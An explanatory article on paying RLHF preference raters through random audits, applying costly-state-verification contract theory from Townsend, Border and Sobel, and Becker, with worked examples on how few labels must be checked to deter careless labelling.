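# Paying preference raters by random audit: costly state verification applied to RLHF labelling

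## Preference labels, the people who write them, and hidden effort

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements. A company shows a paid worker, called a rater, a prompt and two answers from a model, and the rater picks the better answer. This choice is called a preference label. AI companies gather these labels in bulk (one public collection, HH-RLHF, holds more than 300,000) and train their models to give the kinds of answer raters prefer.

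Comparing two long answers carefully takes reading and sometimes research. A rater who clicks at random finishes in a second and leaves the same kind of record, a choice between the two answers, so the company can't tell from the label whether it got the care it paid for. One remedy is the random audit, in which a trusted checker judges a small sample of the labels again and the rater's pay depends on whether the two judgements agree. Economists have studied such contracts since the late 1970s as costly state verification, where one side knows a fact and the other can learn it only by paying for a check. In theory, a few checks can enforce care across a large batch of work, provided that enough money depends on each one.

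### From a choice to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers start with a base model, which only continues text, and train it on examples of questions with good answers until it can answer questions itself. Next they collect preference labels and use them to fit a reward model, a second language model that rates an answer's quality with a single number. Finally, the main model writes many answers to a range of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from May 2023, skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the labelled pairs, but the labels still determine which answers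 count as better.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores. With r_A = 2 and r_B = 1 it gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should choose A. Training works backwards from the observed choices and finds the scores that make them most probable. If raters split 73 to 27 on pairs of this kind, the fitted gap is about 1.

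### Who the raters are

AI companies often get their raters through vendors, which recruit and manage raters and sell their labels. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes one such project, in which software engineers working through the data company Snorkel compared code from two models and chose the one they preferred. According to dev.ua's account of the same investigation, nearly 1,000 engineers gave such feedback, and two of them reported earning $280 per task, each of which took about an hour.

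Other raters work by the hour. The Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) follows a former journalist who answered an advertisement for copywriting work, paid from $45 an hour, and ended up at the vendor Mercor. One of her jobs was to rate a chatbot's conversations with users on whether it followed instructions and struck the right tone. Many of the users seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals are on its platform each week. At the top of the market, recruiters offer lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026).

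Raters paid by the task have an incentive to rush, because working faster raises their hourly earnings. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but raters can still put in the time without thinking very hard. Vendors run their own quality checks, but neither form of pay by itself depends on whether the rater thought carefully about the label.

Models now produce preference labels too, and Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that companies mix human and AI annotations in the same training data. Companies still use people for this work, and Anthropic lists "preference selection" first among the jobs for which it engages workers through data platforms, in a passage of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation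 models, and passes roughly two-thirds of its revenue on to its contractors, according to figures from The Information cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). The same article names Surge AI as a specialist in expert preference data. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms, according to EconoTimes in *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

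These sums cover every kind of training data, and preference labels may be a shrinking part of them. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that demand has moved from plain labelling towards tasks, simulated environments and programs that automatically verify a model's work. The evidence indicates that leading companies still buy human preferences and that the industry supplying them is large and growing, but it does not give a separate figure for the size of the preference business.

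### The coin-flip model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, reduce a rater's care to one number. For each pair, the rater judges with care with probability η and otherwise picks at random. A careful judgement favours A with probability p, the share of the whole population that would prefer A. A random pick favours A half the time. The chance of a label for A is therefore

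ηp + (1 − η)/2.

η is the rater's commitment level. At η = 1 the labels follow the population's preferences, as reward modelling assumes, and at η = 0 they are coin flips. For the pair above, where p = 0.73, a rater with η = 0.6 chooses A about 64% of the time. A reward model fitted to such labels will still score A higher, but by 0.57 instead of the true gap of 1.

A coin flip matches the answer the rater would have chosen with care half the time, so a rater with commitment η gets only (1 − η)/2 of the labels wrong by their own judgment. Experiments in which researchers reverse a random share f of the labels therefore correspond to η = 1 − 2f. For example, reversing 20% of the labels does the same damage as choosing 40% of them by coin flip.

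The model makes the simplifying assumption that η is the same for every pair, easy or hard. Liu, Cai and colleagues also present a variant in which low commitment shrinks the score gap inside the Bradley-Terry formula. The two models differ on obvious cases. Where the true gap is 5, a careful rater picks A more than 99% of the time. Under the coin-flip model with η = 0.6, a rater picks A 80% of the time, whereas a rater whose perceived gap shrinks to 0.6 of its true size still picks A 95% of the time. The variant seems to fit a tired rater better, and the coin-flip model seems to fit one who has stopped reading.

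A company can learn very little from a single label about how the rater chose it. Suppose the company thinks a given label is equally likely to be careful or random, and knows that 73% of people would choose A. A label for B should raise its estimate of the chance that the label was random from 50% to 65%, and a label for A should lower it to 41%. In practice, the company does not know the 73% figure, because that is what it is paying raters to find out. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that it also cannot judge a rater by the finished model, because it pools each rater's labels with those of many others and with AI-generated data.

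Asking raters for written reasons does not help much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. 200 times, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. The participants noticed 9% of these swaps. The justifications they wrote for choices they had never made matched the genuine ones in length and timing.

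### What careless labels do to the model

Random labelling errors do little harm until they are common. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a share of the training labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with settled answers. Accuracy was 84% with clean labels, 80% when a quarter were random, 76% when half were, and 53%, barely above chance, when all were. The labels ranged from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, so the experiment closely but not exactly matches the coin-flip model. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) found the same pattern in the final model. It trained small models by DPO and measured how often their answers beat those of the model before preference training. When fewer than 30% of labels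 were wrong, a ten-point rise in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Beyond 40%, the same rise lowered it by 20 to 30 points. In the coin-flip model, 40% of labels are wrong when η = 0.2, meaning the rater guesses four times in five.

But accuracy can miss the effects of bad labels because it counts only which answer scores higher. In the worked example above, coin flips shrink the gap between scores well before they change the order. Wu found that reversing 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, a change that few companies would notice. The average gap between preferred and rejected answers fell by half once 16% of labels were wrong for a small reward model, and 33% for a larger one. Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. With half the labels reversed, which leaves no information in them, the picks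 were no better than random. Yet the scores the reward model gave its own picks kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

Errors with a pattern are much worse than random ones. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a DPO-trained model ranked 63.3% of test pairs correctly after training on clean labels and 57.0% after training with 40% of labels reversed at random. When the reversals depended on the length of the answers, reversing just 10% of labels lowered the figure to 51.7%. Wu likewise found that reversing the closest 30% of comparisons nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. This matters for the coin-flip model because real carelessness need not be random, and a rater who saves time by always choosing the longer answer may do more damage than one who clicks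 blindly.

The amount of error in real collections is harder to establish. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in HH-RLHF at 39%, and warns that reinforcement learning amplifies the errors a reward model has memorised. Correcting suspect labels does seem to improve the models trained on them. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the quarter of HH-RLHF labels that a reward model disagreed with, and DPO on the altered set produced a better model. In *CleanRM* (2026), every method of correcting for label noise raised the safety scores of the models trained afterwards. One method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.665 to 0.727 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests. But a carefully chosen label can still differ from a model's prediction, and the 39% very probably includes a good deal of honest disagreement.

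### Carelessness, taste and misreporting

A label can differ from the one a company hoped for because the rater was careless, because the rater took care but has different taste, or because the rater formed a view and deliberately reported something else. The coin-flip model represents carelessness as a low η and taste as a p somewhere between 0 and 1. The two are hard to tell apart in the data, since both move a rater's agreement with any second judge towards one half.

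Carelessness and differences of taste call for different treatment. Raters are careless when they make too little effort, and the company can pay them to make more. No bonus will remove differences of taste, and the company may not want to remove them, because a reward model is supposed to learn how opinions differ. A contract that punishes raters for their taste is harmful, because they learn to guess what the checker will like.

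Liu, Wang and colleagues contrast their setting with one that Hao and Duan studied in 2024, in which raters deliberately misstate their preferences to pull the trained model towards their own interests. Such a rater may read every answer closely and has something to gain outside the contract, so losing a few dollars of pay may not be much of a deterrent. The audit proposal is aimed at carelessness, and its theory is strongest for that problem.

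### The contract

In contract theory, the company is the principal, which pays and sets the terms, and the rater is the agent, who does the work and knows more about it. Suppose the principal buys a batch of N = 100 labels at w = $1 each, and labelling carefully takes time and effort worth e = 30 cents per label to the rater. Under flat pay, a careful rater ends the batch $70 better off, while one who flips a coin ends it $100 better off. A contract is incentive compatible if careful, accurate reporting leaves the rater at least as well off as anything else they could do, so flat pay is not incentive compatible. Better contracts are usually judged against the first-best, the payoff the principal would get if it could observe the rater's care directly.

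Large fines would easily close the gap, but limited liability restricts them. Under this rule, an agent cannot lose more than a fixed amount, often the pay for the work, so the rater in the example can forfeit at most $100. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Spot Check Equivalence* that with harsh enough punishment a principal could motivate effort while checking only a small fraction of the work, but that in most real applications pay cannot fall below zero.

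Under the proposal, after the rater submits a batch of N labels, the principal draws k of them at random and has a trusted checker judge those pairs again. The rater loses a stake S where the two judgements disagree and otherwise keeps the full pay. Because the rater cannot know in advance which labels will be drawn, guessing on any of them risks the stake. The checker's time costs more than the rater's, so the principal wants the smallest k that still makes carelessness unprofitable.

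## Costly audits in economic theory, from Townsend to Border and Sobel

The theory behind this contract was first developed to explain ordinary loans and insurance. A firm that issues a bond owes the same amount however its project turns out, unless it goes bankrupt, and many insurance policies leave small losses to the customer. Economic theory suggested that the parties in both cases would benefit from sharing more of the risk by letting payments vary with events. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, attributed the missing risk-sharing to the cost of verifying what happened.

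### Why the repayment is fixed

In Townsend's model, an agent receives a random income that nobody else can see. A second party can learn the amount only through an audit, which is always accurate but uses up resources. Before the income arrives, the two agree which incomes call for an audit and how much the agent will pay in each case. When it arrives, the agent announces whether an audit will take place, and then pays. The agent is risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average, so they want to pay less when their income is low and more when it is high.

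Without an audit, though, the payment cannot depend on income. If the contract asked for 30 from an agent with an income of 60 and 50 from an agent with 100, with no audit in either case, the agent with 100 would claim to have 60 and pay 30, and the other party would not find out. The agent must therefore owe the same amount, C, at every income that is not audited. The agent must also be willing to ask for an audit when the contract calls for one, so the payment after an audit, plus the cost of the audit, must be less than C. Townsend shows that any other contract leads to the same outcome as one that meets these two conditions, so it is enough to consider only contracts that meet them.

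Townsend proves that the incomes to audit are those below some cutoff. An audit costs resources but lets the agent pay less than C, which helps a risk-averse agent most when income is low. He proves the result first for an audit whose cost grows with the relief the agent receives, and then for a fixed-cost audit when the other party is risk-neutral.

The resulting contract looks like a bond. The firm promises C, and if its income is too low it declares bankruptcy, submits to a costly audit and pays less. The contract also looks like an insurance policy with a deductible, where the customer pays a premium of C and files a claim only for losses above a certain size. A share in the firm's profits is harder to sustain, because outside shareholders would need an audit after good years as well as bad ones. The amount of insurance the agent buys depends on the cost of audits, which in one of Townsend's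 examples is a fixed fraction of the payout. When the fraction is zero, the agent has full insurance and every income is subject to audit, and the insurance disappears as the fraction approaches one.

Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, derived the standard debt contract in a model of lending. Under this contract, the lender takes everything the borrower has after a default, which reduces the number of audits needed. Suppose the borrower's income is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and the lender has to collect 30 on average, leaving aside the cost of audits. If the lender takes everything on default, a fixed repayment of about 37 is enough, and the borrower defaults and is audited 37% of the time. If the lender took only half of a defaulting borrower's income, the repayment would have to be about 46, and the borrower would default and be audited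 46% of the time. Gale and Hellwig also found that when costly bankruptcy is possible, firms invest less than they would if lenders could see their income for free.

### Audits by lottery

In both of these models, the principal audits a given report either always or never. Townsend showed that auditing at random can do better, and he regarded this as a major criticism of his main result. For example, suppose an agent holds either 20 or 60, the repayment is fixed at 45, and the principal audits everyone who claims to hold 20. An agent with 60 gives up 45 by paying honestly and all 60 by claiming to hold 20, which is a much bigger loss than is needed to keep the agent honest. If the principal audits only 62.5% of such claims, the lie costs 0.625 × 60 + 0.375 × 20 = 45 on average. An agent who cares only about averages still gains nothing by lying, and the principal avoids three audits in eight.

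Townsend noted that bank inspections and tax audits were already partly random. He could not work out the best random scheme because the mathematics was messy, but he conjectured that the chance of an audit should fall as income rises.

In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) confirmed the conjecture for a risk-neutral principal and agent, who care only about their average payoffs. The principal wants to extract money from an agent of unknown wealth. It chooses how much the agent pays before any audit, the probability of an audit, and how much the agent pays after one. It can use only money as an incentive and may never make a net payment to the agent. Under the most efficient schemes, wealthier agents pay more before the audit and are less likely to be audited, and truthful agents generally get a rebate if the principal audits them.

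Border and Sobel's work was part of a wider study of taxation at Caltech. According to the 1986 Caltech magazine article *The Tax Compliance*, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde had already shown that auditing everyone who reports less than a cutoff raises more money, at lower cost, than auditing tax returns at random. Border and Sobel found schemes that do better than both, in which audits are random but the probability of an audit depends on the report.

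The probability of an audit falls as the reported amount rises because people gain by understating their wealth. An agent with 60 can hide 40 and report 20, but cannot produce 100. A report of 20 could therefore come from any richer agent, while a report of 100 must be true if that is the highest possible wealth. Payments also rise with reported wealth, so a liar saves less by making a higher false report. Auditing therefore deters lying most when it targets the lowest reports, and has no deterrent effect when it targets the highest.

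Rebates work because only an audit can distinguish an honest agent from a liar who made the same report. The principal can raise the payment due on a report when there is no audit, and give the extra back to honest agents when there is one. On average, honest agents pay what they did before, but a liar pays the higher amount whenever there is no audit and never gets the rebate. This makes lying more expensive at the same audit rate, so the principal can audit less often.

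### The audit formulas

Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, restate the result compactly. The agent first hands over everything they claim to have, which proves that they have at least that much. The principal then audits with a probability that depends on the amount. If an audit finds hidden income, the principal takes everything. Otherwise, the principal returns part of the money, and the refund may depend on whether there was an audit.

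Let R(x) be the amount that the principal collects on average from an honest agent with income x. Let τ be the principal's private funds, which limit how far a refund can exceed the money the agent handed over. For a reported income y, the formulas compare every higher income x from which an agent might pretend to have y:

α(y) = the largest value of (R(x) − y) / (x − y), or 0 if that is negative

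β(y) = the largest value of (R(x) − R(y)) / (x + τ), or 0 if that is negative

The audit probability a(y) is whichever of α(y) and β(y) is larger. At the highest income it is zero.

Each formula comes from a limit on how much the principal can charge an unaudited agent. The first limit is that an agent who reports y can't pay more than y. If the principal takes all of y, an agent who has x but reports y loses x if audited, which happens with probability a, and y otherwise. The average loss is ax + (1 − a)y. To deter the lie, this loss must be at least R(x), and solving for a gives α.

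The second limit is that honest agents with income y must pay R(y) on average. After an audit, the principal can at most return their money and add τ. It can then charge them enough when there is no audit to collect R(y) + aτ on average. A liar who reports y faces the same charge and also loses x if audited, so the liar's average loss is ax + R(y) + aτ. Setting this equal to R(x) gives β.

The formulas also show how fixed-repayment debt relates to random audits. Kattwinkel and Preusser prove that, when incomes can take any value in a range, an efficient scheme must randomise its audits unless it collects the same amounts as a debt contract. A debt contract collects a fixed repayment from everyone whose income covers it, and the whole income of everyone else.

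### A case with three incomes

Suppose an agent's income is 20, 60 or 100, and the principal wants to collect 20, 40 and 50 on average at those respective incomes. The principal has no private funds, so τ = 0.

Agents with 60 or 100 might report 20 instead. The first formula gives (40 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.5 for the agent with 60 and (50 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.375 for the agent with 100. The larger figure is α(20) = 0.5. The second formula gives only a third, so the principal audits half of the reports of 20.

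Only an agent with 100 could falsely report 60. Here α is zero, because an agent who has handed over 60 has already paid more than the 50 the principal wants from the richest agent. The second formula gives β(60) = (50 − 40)/100 = 0.1, so the principal audits one such report in ten, and it never audits a report of 100.

An agent who truthfully reports 60 gets the whole 60 back after an audit. To collect 40 on average, the principal must then keep 40/0.9 ≈ 44.44 when there is no audit, and returns about 15.56. These are the net payments from honest agents:

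| Income | Audit probability | Payment without an audit | Payment after an audit | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 44.44 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | no audit | 50 |

Now consider each temptation to under-report:

- An agent with 60 who reports 20 loses 60 half the time and 20 the other half. The average is 40, the same as the honest payment.
- An agent with 100 who reports 60 loses 100 one time in ten and 44.44 otherwise. The average is 10 + 40 = 50, again the same as the honest payment.
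- An agent with 100 who reports 20 loses 100 half the time and 20 the other half. The average is 60, which is 10 more than honesty costs.

None of the three lies is profitable. Two of them leave the agent no better or worse off than telling the truth, so the principal could not audit any less without making one of them profitable. If the agent handed over some other amount, such as 35, the principal would know the report was false and would audit for certain.

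The rebate lets the principal audit less often. If the principal charged 40 for a truthful report of 60, with or without an audit, an agent with 100 who reported 60 would lose 100a + 40(1 − a) on average. For this to reach 50, a has to be one in six instead of one in ten.

If the three incomes are equally common, the scheme in the table collects about 36.67 per agent and requires auditing 20% of agents. A debt contract that raises the same sum has a fixed repayment of 45 and, if audits are certain, requires auditing everyone who reports 20, a third of all agents. Keeping the repayment at 45 but auditing only 62.5% of those reports, as in the two-income case above, lowers the share to 20.8%. With these numbers, nearly all of the reduction in audits comes from randomising, and very little comes from the more elaborate payment schedule.

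Border did not expect rebates to enter tax law. He told the Caltech magazine that it might not be fair for a government to throw dice and reward some honest taxpayers but not others. Under the theory, only certain income groups get rebates, and which groups do depends on how incomes are distributed. In the example, the agents with 20 never get one, because the principal already keeps everything they hand over when it doesn't audit and so can't charge them more in exchange for a rebate.

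### Agents who dislike gambles

In this example, an honest agent with 60 has a one-in-ten chance of keeping all 60 and a nine-in-ten chance of keeping about 15.56. The average is 20, but a risk-averse agent would rather have 20 for certain. If the agent's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money they keep, the lottery is worth about as much to them as a certain 18.7.

Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, studied risk-averse agents. They found that in very general circumstances the principal should still audit some reports at random and reward the agents it finds to be truthful. A small reward exposes an honest agent to hardly any risk, and because only honest agents receive it, it makes lying relatively less attractive. As the reward grows, so does the risk, and the principal has to compensate agents by collecting less from them on average,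 so risk aversion limits the size of the reward.

### When the stakes have no limit

Risk neutrality sets no such limit, and the theory can then break down, most simply when punishment is unlimited. According to the Caltech article, early economic studies of tax evasion, which followed Gary Becker's 1968 paper on crime as a rational choice, implied that an efficient tax system would torture and hang anyone it caught cheating. Few people would risk cheating, so enforcement would cost almost nothing.

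Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) give an exact version in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*. Students mark their own home exams on a scale from 0 to 1, and the teacher can retest some of them. Suppose the teacher retests a small share ε of the students and gives anyone who lied a grade of −2/ε. The average penalty for lying is then 2 for any ε above 0, while a lie can gain at most 1. No version of the scheme is the best one, because the teacher can always halve the number of retests and double the penalty, but at ε = 0 nothing deters a liar.

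The problem has a definite answer again once punishment is limited. Suppose the worst possible grade is −ξ and no honest student may get less than they earned. Meir and colleagues show that the best schemes then choose a threshold γ, give γ to everyone who reports less, and retest a student who reports a higher grade t with probability (t − γ)/(t + ξ). With γ = 0.5 and a worst grade of 0, a student who reports 0.9 faces a 44% chance of a retest. The chance falls to 21% if the worst grade is −1, and to 4% if it is −9. Retests become more likely as the reported grade rises because students gain by overstating. Tax audits follow the reverse pattern because taxpayers gain by understating.

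Limited liability rules out extreme punishments, but the principal might try extreme rewards instead. In the three-income example, private funds of τ = 900 lower the audit probability for a report of 60 from 0.1 to 10/(100 + 900) = 0.01. An honest agent who is audited gets back the 60 and receives another 900. To fund this reward, the principal keeps about 49.49 when there is no audit, and it still collects 40 on average. An agent with 100 who reports 60 still loses 50 on average, so it has no reason to lie. More private funds would make audits even rarer, but the principal can't eliminate them, because it pays the rewards only after an audit.

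An optimal contract may not exist. Border and Sobel constructed an example in which the principal's revenue can come arbitrarily close to an upper bound that no contract attains. Their rule against net payments to the agent excludes such contracts. Mookherjee and Png suggested that the problem becomes trivial when agents are risk-neutral, because contracts can then come arbitrarily close to the first-best.

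That is true when every agent can afford the largest payment in the scheme. Suppose the incomes were 60, 80 and 100, and the average payments 40, 45 and 50. Every agent could pay 50 in advance, so the principal could charge everyone close to 50 and refund the difference to the poorer ones through very rare, very large rewards. Audits could then be as rare as the principal liked.

But it is not true when some agents are too poor to do this. Snyder (1999), in *Bounding the benefits of stochastic auditing*, proved that limited liability then keeps the outcome at least a fixed distance from the first-best, however large the rewards. In the three-income example, an agent with 20 can't put up 50, or even 40. A report of 20 therefore costs an unaudited liar at most 20, and only the risk of an audit can deter the lie. The principal's private funds appear in the formula for β but not in the one for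 α, so the audit probability for a report of 20 stays at one half.

Snyder's proof concerns an investor who has no money of their own and borrows an amount K for a project whose average return is M. The lender must audit a reported return of x with probability at least (K − x)/M whenever x is less than K. If returns are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the loan is 40, the lender must audit a report of 0 at least 80% of the time and a report of 20 at least 40% of the time, and must audit at least 16% of projects overall. So very rare audits require either unlimited punishments, or unlimited rewards for agents who can all put up enough money in advance.

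### What the theory assumes

These results assume a single principal that sets every payment and bears the consequences of every audit. This is an idealisation even in taxation, where, as the Caltech article points out, Congress sets taxes and fines with aims besides revenue, and the tax authority controls only the audits.

The theory also assumes that an audit is conclusive, but the tax code is ambiguous in many places, so even a careful audit may not establish a person's true income.

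The principal must also commit to the audits it announces. If the contract works, everyone reports honestly, so each audit costs money and uncovers nothing, and the principal would rather skip it. According to *Financial Contracts and Enforcement*, random audits do better when both sides are fully committed to the original contract, but non-random debt contracts are best when commitment is limited.

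Finally, the principal deals with one agent at a time, and what it learns about one has no bearing on another. Economists have begun to relax this assumption. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) considers several claimants to one estate, each of whom can exaggerate their claim. The rule that needs the fewest audits gives everyone the same amount, up to the size of their claim, because this division makes exaggeration least profitable. The result still depends on perfect audits of all the claimants at once.

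With preference labels, the hidden fact is whether the rater took care, which is the rater's own choice, unlike income in these models. By submitting a label, a rater implicitly claims to have chosen it carefully, whether or not that is true. A tax authority can single out low reported incomes, but no label is more suspicious than the rest, so the simplest scheme audits every label with the same probability. Because a rater can lose only a limited amount of pay, that probability can't shrink towards zero. Its lowest workable value depends on how much effort the rater saves by guessing and how much pay an audit can take away.

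## How few labels must be audited when the audit is always right

A tax audit reveals what the taxpayer earned, but an audit of a preference label reveals only which answer was better. It doesn't reveal whether the rater looked at the answers, because a rater who guesses will be right half the time.

Suppose that audits are always right because every pair has one better answer, which both the checker and any careful rater will find. Suppose also that raters care only about their average earnings. A careful, honest rater then never fails an audit, and a rater who guesses fails half the time. Finding the better answer and reporting the other one takes as much work as honesty and fails every audit, so nobody would do it without a reward from outside the contract. The contract therefore mainly has to deter guessing.

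The case for auditing every label with the same probability depends on neither answer being a stronger sign of low effort than the other. Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, models an analyst whose hidden effort makes a report more likely to be right. If both answers are equally likely to be right and effort helps equally with each, the report alone carries no information about effort. But if lazy raters tended to click the answer on the left, left-hand choices would warrant more audits.

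### Staking the pay for one label

Let a be the probability that the principal audits a given label. A careful rater earns w − e on it, the pay minus the cost of care. A guesser saves e, but loses the stake S whenever the principal audits the label and the guess is wrong, which happens with probability a/2. Care pays when

aS/2 ≥ e.

More general models give the same condition. In Ye's model, the smallest bonus that motivates effort is the cost of the effort divided by how much the effort raises the chance of earning the bonus. Here, care raises a rater's chance of keeping the stake by a/2, so the stake must be at least 2e/a.

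*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies students who grade each other's essays. The teacher checks some of the grades and gives a fixed reward for the rest. On checked grades, careful grading earns a higher average reward than the best method that takes no effort. The lowest audit probability that works is the effort of grading carefully, measured in the same units as the reward, divided by that difference. No student's reward depends on what the others do, so at that probability careful grading is the best choice even if everyone else is guessing.

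If a rater can lose only the pay for the audited label, then S = w and the principal must audit a share 2e/w of the labels. When care costs 40% of the pay, that share is 80%. When care costs more than half the pay, even auditing every label is not enough.

Auditing 80% of labels is rarely worthwhile, because hiring raters then saves money only if the checker costs more than five times as much per label as they do. If raters get $1 a label and the checker costs $3, the company pays $100 to the raters and $240 to the checker for 100 labels, a total of $340. The checker could have labelled all 100 pairs for $300.

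### Staking the pay for the batch

Now suppose the principal draws k labels at random from a batch of N, and the rater loses the pay for the whole batch if any of the k audits fails. Consider a rater who guesses on a share s of the labels. Each audit has a chance s of landing on a guess, and the guess is wrong half the time, so the rater passes each audit with probability 1 − s/2 and all of them with probability (1 − s/2)^k. After subtracting the cost of care on the other labels, the rater earns on average

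N × [w(1 − s/2)^k − e(1 − s)].

The formula treats the draws as independent. In practice the principal would not check the same label twice, which makes guessing on part of the batch slightly riskier but doesn't change the risk of guessing on all of it.

The principal is less likely to notice a few guesses than many, but a rater who gains by guessing on a few labels gains more by guessing on all of them. Each extra guess saves the same effort, and with two or more audits it adds less to the chance of losing the batch's pay than the one before, because the rater can lose that pay only once. The expression above is a straight line in s when k = 1 and curves upwards when k is larger, so its highest value is always at s = 0 or s = 1. The principal therefore only has to make guessing on every label unprofitable.

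A rater who takes care throughout earns N(w − e). One who guesses throughout earns Nw/2^k on average. Care is at least as good when w/2^k ≤ w − e, or

k ≥ log₂(w/(w − e)).

This result does not depend on the size of the batch. A larger batch lets a careless rater save more effort, but it raises the pay they stand to lose in the same proportion.

When e = 0.4w, the formula gives 0.74, so one audit is enough. For a batch of 100 labels at $1 each, a careful rater nets $60, while one who guesses on every label averages $50 and one who guesses on half averages $55.

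When e = 0.9w, the formula gives 3.3, so the principal needs four audits. A careful rater now nets only $10. Guessing on every label would net an average of $12.50 with three audits, but nets $6.25 with four. A rater who guesses on half the labels does worse still, losing more than $13 on average, because they spend $45 worth of effort on the other half and still lose the $100 more than two times in three.

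The same one or four audits are enough for 1,000 labels or 100,000. Each extra audit halves what a guesser can expect to earn, so the number of audits needed rises slowly even when care is very expensive. If care cost 99% of the pay, seven audits would be enough.

Liu, Cai and colleagues remark that a single check is enough to motivate a worker who is indifferent to risk. With limited liability, this holds only if the pay is high enough. When care costs the worker 90 cents per label, one audit deters guessing only if the company pays at least $1.80 per label. On a batch of 1,000, the company would spend an extra $800 to avoid three audits, so more audits are usually cheaper.

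Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, proposed a similar rule for tasks that contain hidden questions with known answers. In one version, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles for each of three hidden questions the worker gets right, but drops to zero if any of those answers is wrong. Workers can skip questions they are unsure about. With G hidden two-option questions, a worker who guesses every answer earns an average of 1/2^G of the maximum. Under the more common rule, which pays separately for each correct answer, the same worker averages half the maximum, whatever G is.

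Shah and Zhou tested their approach on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with more than 900 pairings of workers and tasks. Data quality improved, often at least twofold, for the same cost or less. The option to skip probably accounts for some of the improvement.

The formula for k also leaves out the speed of guessing. Suppose a rater can click through 60 batches of 100 in the time it takes to label one with care. With four audits per batch, the guesser earns an average of $375 in that time, against $100 for the careful rater. The company could cap the number of batches per rater or drop raters who fail. It could also use six audits per batch, which would cut the guesser's average earnings to about $94.

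### Rare checks and heavy penalties

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, made the general case for combining rare checks with large penalties. If offenders care only about average outcomes, deterrence depends on the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment. Because catching criminals is expensive, Becker concluded that society then loses least when the probability is close to zero and the punishment is correspondingly severe. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*, credit him with the first proof that the best fine in this case equals the offender's entire wealth.

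Staking the whole batch applies the same idea, with the batch's pay in place of wealth. If the principal audits four labels and pays $1 per label, the chance of checking a given label is 4 in 1,000 for a batch of 1,000 and 4 in 100,000 for a batch of 100,000. The stake rises from $1,000 to $100,000, so the chance multiplied by the stake is $4 in both cases. The audit rate can approach zero only because the stake keeps growing. A batch of any fixed size still has a minimum audit rate, much as Snyder found for borrowers with limited liability.

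In practice, the stake cannot grow very large. At five minutes a label, 100,000 labels would take one person about four years of full-time work, and few people would wait that long to learn whether they will be paid. The law may also limit how much pay a company can withhold.

Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally believe that raising the chance of conviction deters more crime than raising the punishment. In his theory, this implies that offenders enjoy risk. A rater who likes gambling might likewise prefer a couple of minutes of clicking for a 1-in-16 chance of $100 to a certain gain of $10. More audits would help, since seven would cut the chance to 1 in 128. A rater who dislikes risk is easier to deter, because honest work carries no risk as long as audits are always right.

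The other problem is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. A checker could be just as reluctant to mark a label wrong if that would cost the rater a month's wages.

Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, review further objections, including that offenders may be unable to pay large fines and that courts sometimes convict innocent people. They also point out that the model applies to any principal who monitors an agent, and that the economist Eric Rasmusen called the extreme version a "boiling in oil" contract. They show that Becker's conclusion, derived under standard theory, also holds under cumulative prospect theory, in which people treat losses differently from gains and misjudge small probabilities. This is some reassurance for a scheme that relies on raters taking a very small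 chance of an audit seriously.

### Shortcuts that beat guessing

The calculations so far assume that a careless label is wrong half the time, but a lazy rater may be able to do better. Gao and colleagues point out that a student can notice an essay's length, formatting and grammar without really reading it, and a rater can do the same with two answers from a model. If these features are at all correlated with quality, a rater who relies on them is more likely to pass an audit than one who guesses.

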